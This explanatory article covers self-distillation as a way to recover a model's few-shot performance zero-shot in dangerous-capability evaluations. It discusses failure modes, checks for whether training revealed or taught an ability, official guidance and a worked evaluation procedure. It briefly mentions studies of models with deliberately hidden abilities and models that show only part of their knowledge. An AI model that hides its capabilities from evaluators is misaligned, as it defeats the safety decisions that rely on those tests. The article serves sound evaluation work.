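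If the topic matters so little, a gain after training is weak evidence that the student absorbed the method shown in the examples.

In September 2026, Tian, Liu and colleagues varied how much of the solution the teacher saw (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*). They trained three Qwen3 models on 29,434 mathematics problems. Each score below is an average over three competitions.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
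|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a suitable method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A general way to view the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The category hints averaged 18 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solutions. Over three training runs, the hints beat the full solutions by an average of 1.0 point with the 4B model and 0.5 points with the 8B model, and tied with the 1.7B model. The gains over the untrained models are inflated because each trained score is the best of eight saved versions of the model on the test itself.

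If a teacher can teach well when given only the category of problem, it should not need a reference solution, which is encouraging for teachers given worked examples instead. But a worked example also shows a complete solution to another problem, which none of the hints did. The hints may also have contributed much less than the table suggests, because Tian and colleagues turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, and their main comparison does not include a student whose teacher saw no hint.

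### When the examples do not help the teacher

Recent models do about as well on school mathematics without examples as with them, so self-distillation has no gap to close. When examples lower performance, a student that imitates the few-shot teacher will get worse too.

A large few-shot gap does not guarantee a large gain from self-distillation. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra material on three benchmarks for AI agents. How much the material helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student gained. A better predictor was whether the teacher disagreed with the student mainly at the steps where the student went wrong.

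In an extreme case from *PAST*, the task is to write ten identical binary digits, and a student that picks each digit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and predicts it at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the digits itself. But that last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student's earlier digits are. The teacher's predictions therefore average out to the student's original even odds, and the student learns nothing.

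Students can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only the question wrote about "the given solution". Shenfeld and colleagues' students similarly referred to text they had not been given.

### When the teacher repeats the same mistake

Training on majority answers can reinforce errors over several rounds, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder problems. The paper's remedy is to check answers with a tool and give verified ones more weight in the vote.

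Some kinds of reinforcement learning make weak majorities especially influential. If a share f of the attempts agree with the chosen answer, training reinforces each of those attempts with a weight of

√((1 − f) / f)

An answer with 80% support gets a weight of 0.5, while one with 20% support gets 2. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore reinforces an answer only when it is clearly ahead of the others.

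Training can still work when some majority votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each update combines many problems, so unrelated errors mostly cancel. If a random fraction ε of the right-or-wrong marks are flipped, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 30% flipped, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

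The researchers found similar results with real majority votes. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. But when the researchers flipped marks by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, the errors added up and the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

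Wilson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, not few-shot teachers, but the distinction probably applies to both. Few-shot examples can cause shared errors when the teacher sees the same examples for every problem. If all eight examples have whole-number answers, the teacher might round fractions on many problems, and the student would learn to round too. Using different examples for different problems should reduce this risk.

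Self-distillation may be more likely to fail with small models. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text lost accuracy after training on the answers it gave most often. The paper suggests that the model's answers were too similar to one another, so training reinforced early mistakes.

### When the gain does not carry over

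*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested whether a habit learned on one task would help on another. The models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing sets of three and learning whether each set followed the rule. They tended to propose sets that fit their current guess, which makes a wrong guess hard to detect. Prompts encouraging them to seek counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

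The researchers then trained models to behave this way without the prompts and tested them on the Blicket test, a different rule-discovery task. An 8-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 32% to 34%, while a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 57% to 77%. The larger model had clearly learned something that applied beyond the training task. The original prompts gave advice instead of worked examples, so the result may not hold for a few-shot gap.

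Gains can also disappear when the same model answers in a different way. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off and put worked examples in the teacher's prompt.

| Test | Thinking off, before and after training | Thinking on, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 21.1% → 30.6% | 67.4% → 64.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (another student competition) | 11.7% → 16.1% | 43.5% → 45.7% |

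Which student scores best can depend on how they are tested. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with thinking on, the Qwen student whose teacher saw the complete reasoning scored about 0.6 points higher than the one whose teacher saw nothing extra. When both answered directly, it scored 10.8 points lower. The other student's direct answers were longer, and it fell behind when the researchers counted only the first 4,000 tokens.

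Self-distillation can also fail on harder problems. With thinking mode off, Kim and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC 2023 from 67% to 73%, but lowered it on the harder AIME 2024 from 25% to 23%.

Less is known about what happens when a developer puts the examples back in the prompt after training. Adding one example lowered the score of every edited model in Skianis and Likas's study, but those models had not gone through self-distillation. Ichihara and colleagues did not test their student models with examples in the prompt. If examples still raise a student's score, training has not given it their full benefit.

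### Which failures would an evaluator notice?

An evaluator might train a model to reveal a hidden ability and then report only the new zero-shot score. If the training did as much damage as training on aided answers did in Kim and colleagues' work, that score could badly underestimate the ability. The evaluator can avoid this by also testing the original model, with and without examples, and keeping the highest fair score.

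Formatting can cause the same error. When Ichihara and colleagues' teacher was given physics examples, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 18.7% after training. But the share of its answers in a valid format also fell, from 98% to 46%, and accuracy among the valid answers rose from 24% to about 41%. The 41% may overstate the student's ability, since it could have failed to finish mainly on the hardest problems, but the raw score alone would suggest that the student had simply become worse at mathematics.

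When training transfers narrowly, evaluators also underestimate a model if they train it on one task and treat a low score on another as proof of inability. The 8-billion-parameter model's result on the Blicket test would have been easy to misread this way.

Other failures can go unnoticed because of how the models are tested. Kaur and colleagues' student models matched or beat the original models when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and their losses became clear only at limits of about 32,000 tokens or more. Testing on the training problems can also hide a loss on new ones.

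It is also easy to miss that a gain has another cause, because the higher score is real. Shared errors are the hardest to detect without correct answers, because the model's answers become more consistent as it converges on a wrong one.

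## How can an evaluator tell an ability revealed from one newly taught?

The best evidence that training revealed an ability is a few-shot score from before the training. If the original model already solved the problems with a few worked examples in its prompt, either its weights held the skill or the examples supplied it. Other checks can help an evaluator choose between those explanations, but none is conclusive, and the difference between revealing and teaching is partly one of degree. For many safety decisions, the few-shot score is enough and the training is unnecessary.

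Suppose a model fails nearly every question on a chemistry test, then gets most of them right after training. It may already have had the chemistry knowledge but misread the questions, or it may have learned the chemistry from the training text, as Shenfeld and colleagues' model learned about disasters that happened after its original training. The final score could be the same in either case.

*Bits That Count* (2026) describes a model that has dangerous knowledge but hasn't been given the right prompt as a different problem from a model that lacks the knowledge. The risks differ because anyone who can write a prompt might bring out the first model's ability, while the second model would have to be trained by someone with the right data.

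### Did the original model already have the skill?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so its score with worked examples in the prompt shows what the existing weights can do. If a model scores 73% with eight worked examples and a self-distilled version scores 71% without them, the training need not have added any skill. A self-distilled score of 90% would be harder to explain without new skill, because it is 17 points higher than the original model scored with the examples.

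The student and the original model can have the same total score but solve different problems. The evaluator should therefore count how many problems the student solves among those that the original model failed both with and without examples, preferably over several attempts.

The examples themselves might have taught the model something. Pan and colleagues' larger models learned arbitrary codes from their prompts, for instance. So the evaluator also has to ask how much the examples could have taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider a task made up of n separate concepts, where the learner has to see each one at least once. If every example shows one concept at random, seeing them all takes an average of

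n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples. For 50 concepts, that is about 225. Eight examples can show at most eight of the 50, so if they raise accuracy on all 50, the model must have known most of the material already.

Even a short example can teach something important, because one line may contain the single fact the model lacked, such as which catalyst a reaction needs.

Self-distillation makes outside information fairly easy to trace. The teacher's answers come from the original weights and the prompt, so without a filter, the only new information in the training comes from the worked examples and the practice problems. A filter that checks answers against known solutions adds at most one bit for each answer marked right or wrong, so marking 10,000 answers adds at most 10,000 bits. A majority vote adds no outside information because the votes are the model's own answers.

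But a model can also gain skill through practice, with hardly any outside information. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Many rounds of self-training might do something similar on a smaller scale. One short round of imitation gives the model less opportunity to gain skill this way, which is a good reason to prefer it in an evaluation.

### Does the gain appear on different problems?

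If a student trains on algebra and also gets better at geometry, it can't just be copying algebra solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues found this kind of transfer for many of the abilities they had hidden, where training on one topic restored the ability on others. This is some evidence that training revealed the ability, but not proof, because the student may have learned a new general habit, such as checking its answers, that helps with every topic.

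A gain that stays within the training topic is even harder to interpret. If training on algebra raises a model's scores in algebra but not in another subject, the model may have newly learned algebra, or it may have already known both subjects and learned to show only its knowledge of algebra.

Average scores can also hide which types of problem improved. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule which improves predictions by one bit on 10% of the problems improves the average by only 0.1 bits. An evaluator should therefore report results for each type of problem as well as the overall score.

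### What do scrambled examples show?

Another proposed check is to scramble the examples and see whether the gain disappears. If it does, the content of the examples mattered. But the gain would disappear whether the examples taught the model a new ability or revealed one it already had, so this check alone can't distinguish the two.

The test works better with two kinds of damaged examples. One kind keeps the questions and format but gives wrong answers, and the other replaces everything with nonsense of the same length.

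| Real examples | Wrong answers | Nonsense | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | No help | The examples mostly identify the task |
| Help | No help | No help | The model uses the answers, perhaps to learn something new |
| Help | Help | Help | The cause is something other than the content, such as the prompt's length or a scoring fault |

The first row is the best evidence for a revealed ability, because wrong answers are unlikely to teach a model how to get right ones. Min and colleagues' results with random labels mostly fit this row. The second row is inconclusive, because a model might ignore its own knowledge and copy the faulty reasoning in the examples. Wrong answers would then cancel the gain even though the model already had the skill.

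The evaluator can run this check on the original model's prompt without any training. Repeating it with the teacher's prompt during self-distillation takes more work, but the evaluator can then also tell whether the training produced the gain.

### How little training is enough?

If a model already has an ability, a small change should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

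Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can store only 400 bytes, or about five lines of text, which is very little room for a new skill. However, the gap here was between a model before and after fine-tuning, so the few-shot gap may differ.

The number of weights sets only an upper limit on what the model learned. Donoway and colleagues try to measure the information more directly, with a quantity they call excess description length, or EDL. It starts from the model's loss on each correct answer, measured in bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 0.87 has a loss of 0.2 bits. Then

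EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on test problems. Roughly, EDL adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits. The first already has the ability and needs only one example to reach 0.2 bits, where it stays. The second has to learn the task, and each example lowers its loss by 0.028 bits, so it needs 100 examples to reach 0.2 bits.

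| | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ability revealed: test loss | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Ability revealed: EDL | 2.8 bits (0.28 per example) | 2.8 bits (0.03 per example) |
| Ability taught: test loss | 2.7 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Ability taught: EDL | 1.5 bits (0.15 per example) | 141 bits (1.41 per example) |

Both models end up equally good, but the second absorbed about 50 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues propose EDL per example as another sign, since it falls for the first model and rises for the second. Total EDL would be misleading after 10 examples, when the second model has the lower total only because it has hardly learned anything.

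*Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that a single example was often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching a model multiplication in advance made its ability on a later task look revealed rather than newly taught, and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is fairly strong evidence for the measure, because the researchers knew which models had the skill. They also shuffled the training labels at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero.

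EDL is limited as a test, however, because its value depends on the training settings. A model that quickly learns the answer format can also look as if it is revealing an ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their analysis covers ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

Self-distillation adds another difficulty. The training labels are the teacher's own answers, so EDL would measure how much the student learned from the teacher. It would not show whether the teacher's skill came from its weights or from the examples in its prompt.

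### Training every model before comparing them

One model may beat another on a test only because its developer trained it on similar problems. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. After this adjustment, many reported cases of abilities emerging suddenly in larger models largely disappeared.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, with zero-shot prompts throughout. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after. If there were no ties, two benchmarks would on average rank 76%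 of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after.

This method makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training problems, and Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000, which is plenty to teach a model something. They describe the result as a model's "potential". For models without instruction training, they could predict the rankings after fine-tuning fairly well from how accurately each model had predicted ordinary text beforehand (τ = 0.78). So the models already differed before fine-tuning in a way that mattered to the rankings, but the difference could have been in their ability to learn as well as in what they already knew.

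In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used far less outside information. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. Then they trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding the most common answer among its attempts.

Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions started about 27 points ahead on average, but almost all of that lead disappeared after Wang and Heckel trained every model with their own method. This suggests much of the earlier fine-tuning had revealed skills the base model already had.

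Two things weaken this evidence. The initial scores came from other papers, so differences in testing may explain some of the 27 points. The second stage of training also used about 38,000 of the model's own answers, so the base model may have gained some skill through practice.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead, though. They had trained on text from a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this improved their reasoning in a way that familiarity with the task could not. So the comparison can point to a newly taught ability as well as to one that was revealed.

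One solved case can matter a lot when models are trained to read a patient's records and name the illness. With a solved case, Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9% to 42.3% after both stages of training, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. When Wang and Heckel left out the solved case for another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25.0%. Training had rewarded it for matching its own majority vote, which was repeatedly the same answer.

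Wang and Heckel also fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the same benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator who fine-tunes on only one dataset and gets a low score therefore learns little about what the model could do.

To check that the models weren't just memorising the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Both halves came from the same set of competition problems, though, so this doesn't show whether the gains carry over to different kinds of problem.

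### Is the difference only one of degree?

One objection to all these tests is that there is no sharp line between revealing and teaching. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to measure how much someone has to add to a model for it to reach a given score on a task. The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training data or a set of changes to the weights.

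For some tasks, a very short program can greatly improve a model's score. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving on the same benchmark until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. These lengths are upper limits on what is needed, because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found.

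Most people would probably say that 545 bytes revealed an ability and that 6.2 gigabytes taught one. Many cases fall in between, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled place to draw the line. The answer also depends on the target score, since a short program may get a model to 70% while the next ten points require a much longer one.

A developer's training can change where a skill falls on this scale. After SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B went through their usual post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. This may be partly because the post-training data included problems from the same benchmarks.

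The objection seems right, but an evaluator can still report the amount of outside help next to each score, such as eight public examples or 5,000 expert solutions. This is more useful than labeling the ability as revealed or newly taught, because the main question for a threat assessment is whether an attacker could get that help.

### What does the official guidance cover?

Three official bodies have published advice relevant to such a test. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, issued *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests for outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. The US standards agency released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

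None of these bodies puts much emphasis on few-shot prompts. The Network's examples of prompt changes are clearer instructions, better formatting and different reasoning settings. The AI Security Institute's summary of the protocol lists tools, multiple attempts, groups of cooperating models and prompts that encourage planning. Neither list includes worked examples. The announcement of NIST's draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's scope but doesn't discuss types of prompt.

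The Network's general advice to divide problems into three sets with no overlap still applies: two to five problems for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. It calls tuning on the final problems "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The percentages are only a starting point, since the number of problems in each set matters more.

The Network also recommends scoring every output the same way, but allowing different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. This supports giving a model worked examples if they help. Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including the ones they dropped. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results, set a baseline and run a pilot study first.

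### A procedure for the test

The Network's three sets don't include one for worked examples, so an evaluator who wants to measure the few-shot gap needs a fourth. The whole test could then go as follows.

1. Put the problems into separate pools for first experiments, worked examples, tuning and final scoring. Remove near-copies that appear in more than one pool.
2. Choose one scoring script and read some of the outputs to check that it finds the answers, both with and without examples.
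3. Use the tuning pool to write a clear zero-shot instruction and to try several sets of examples in several orders. Keep the same instruction in both prompts.
4. Test the original model on the final pool, first zero-shot and then with the chosen examples.
5. Self-distil the model on the tuning problems, with the chosen examples in the teacher's prompt. Hold back some tuning problems for choosing the training settings.
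6. Train a control in the same way on answers that the model wrote without examples.
7. Test both trained models zero-shot on the final pool, without making any more changes.

An evaluator who tests every condition on the same final problems can compare the conditions problem by problem. Reusing the problems doesn't bias the result as long as nobody uses them to choose prompts or training settings.

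The evaluator should also report the range of scores across example sets. If one set raises accuracy by 20 points and four others by about 2, the evaluator should check whether the first set contains a fact that the others lack or solutions to some of the test problems.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer will add strong safeguards to a model if it scores at least 65% on a test. The final pool has 400 problems. All the results in this example are invented.

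| Model and prompt | Problems solved | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 208 | 52% | 47–57% |
| Original, eight examples | 292 | 73% | 69–77% |
| Self-distilled, zero-shot | 284 | 71% | 67–75% |
| Control, zero-shot | 220 | 55% | 50–60% |

The few-shot gap is 73 − 52 = 21 points. After training, the share of the gap recovered is

(71 − 52) / (73 − 52) = 90%

To find the uncertainty in the gap, the evaluator counts the problems on which the two prompts gave different results. Say the original model solved 100 problems only with examples and 16 only without them. With b = 100, c = 16 and n = 400, the standard error of the difference is

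√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(116 − 84² / 400) / 400 = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is about twice that on each side, so the gap is 21 ± 5 points. It is very unlikely to be an accident of which problems were in the test.

The 90% is less certain. Suppose the original model, given examples, solved 30 problems that the student failed, and the student solved 22 that the original model failed. The student is then 2 points behind, give or take about 3.5. If the gap is exactly 21 points, the share recovered could be from about 74% to 107%. Reporting it as "about 90%" is fine, but another method that recovered 95% would not be clearly better.

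The control gained 3 points without learning from the examples, so perhaps 3 of the student's 19 points came from the training itself and the other 16 from the examples. The evaluator can also look at the 92 problems that the original model failed under both prompts. The student solved only 22 of the problems that the original model failed with examples, so it can have solved at most 22 of these 92. If it solved 8, luck might explain it. If it solved 20, and kept solving them on repeated attempts while the original model kept failing, the training probably did more than reproduce the effect of the examples.

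In this case the evaluator can conclude that the original model passes the threshold when given eight worked examples. This was clear before any training, because the whole interval for the few-shot score lies above 65%. The student's score also shows that the model can do nearly as well without examples in its prompt. A developer who ran only the zero-shot test would have placed the model 13 points below the threshold.

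If the student had scored only 58%, the self-distillation would have failed, but the few-shot score would still be valid. If the student had scored 85%, it would have passed the threshold by more, but the evaluator could not have concluded that the examples had revealed all of that ability.

None of these scores is an upper limit on what the model could do. The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of problems, so the evaluator should repeat the training at least once and report how much the results change.

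A smaller test could have been inconclusive. If the whole benchmark had 400 problems and the evaluator kept 100 for the final test, the few-shot interval would run from about 64% to 82%, and the student's from 62% to 80%. Both include the 65% threshold, so the evaluator could no longer be confident that the model had passed. The few-shot gap would still be clearly above zero, at 21 ± 10 points.

The report should give all four scores, the number of problems, the prompts, the scoring script, the amount of training, and every set of examples with its source. A reader can judge the risk much better from "The model scored 73% with eight examples from a public textbook" than from "elicitation raised the score by 21 points".

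### When is the training worth doing?

Self-distillation is often unnecessary. If the few-shot score is fair and clearly above the threshold, it is enough to show that the model has the ability. Training takes time, can damage the model, and raises the question of whether it taught the ability, which the few-shot score mostly avoids. Self-distillation is more useful when the evaluator can't easily put the examples in the prompt.

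Long agent tasks are one such case. A worked example might be a complete record of commands, files and error messages. If each record takes 50,000 tokens, eight take 400,000, and the agent has to keep them in its prompt at every step. They may not fit, and if they do, they leave less room for the task. A student could learn from these records and then start with an almost empty prompt.

This use of self-distillation still needs testing. The evidence that self-distillation closes a few-shot gap comes mainly from short problems, and small changes in behaviour can add up over a long task. The Network leaves agent tests outside the scope of its guidance because they raise extra problems, such as how to set up the software around the model.

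The same approach helps when other material, such as a long contract the model has to analyse, already fills the context window. Snell and colleagues used it to train on eight examples when only four fitted in the prompt.

A test may also have to use the exact prompt from a product. The Network recommends test conditions close to real use where practical, and a prompt with eight solved problems may differ greatly from the product's prompt. In that case, the evaluator can train and test the student with the product's prompt. But the student has different weights from the model that customers use, so the original model's score is better evidence of what customers will get. The student's score is evidence of what someone could get out of the model.

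### Access and auditing

Anyone can run a few-shot test through an ordinary chat interface, but self-distillation requires the weights or a service that trains the model for the user. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as part of "white-box" access, the deepest of their three levels, which they think may be suitable when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

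A lack of time can hinder evaluators as much as a lack of access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, Apollo and the UK institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough for a few-shot test, but it leaves little time to train several student models and find out why one failed.

A developer can let evaluators upload training text and test the resulting model through a restricted interface, without handing over the weights. That would be enough for off-policy self-distillation, where the training data is a set of problems and answers. On-policy training requires a more capable interface because it also needs the teacher's probabilities for each new attempt. Charnock and colleagues warn that such access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, though they think technical and legal safeguards can probably limit these risks.

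If the developer doesn't give an evaluator training access, the evaluator can still report the few-shot score and ask the developer to run the self-distillation. The evaluator would then need a way to check the developer's work.

Off-policy self-distillation is fairly easy to check because all its training data is readable text. An auditor can search the worked examples, the practice problems and the teacher's saved answers for solutions to the final test problems, facts the original model may not have known, and answers that came from another model. They can also repeat the training from the same files.

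Reading everything may take too long, but a sample can catch common problems. If 2% of the saved answers contain leaked solutions, the chance that a random sample of 200 includes none of them is

0.98²⁰⁰ = 1.8%

The auditor would probably miss one leaked solution among 10,000 answers, so they should also search the files for matches with the final test problems.

On-policy training leaves a less complete record. An auditor can read the teacher's prompt and the student's attempts, but the teacher's probabilities are much harder to interpret than a written answer.

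Even a complete record of the training text may not be enough to predict what the training will do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model became much worse at mathematics even though every training answer was correct. An auditor reading those answers might have noticed that they were short and confident, but would still have needed to test the model to find the damage.
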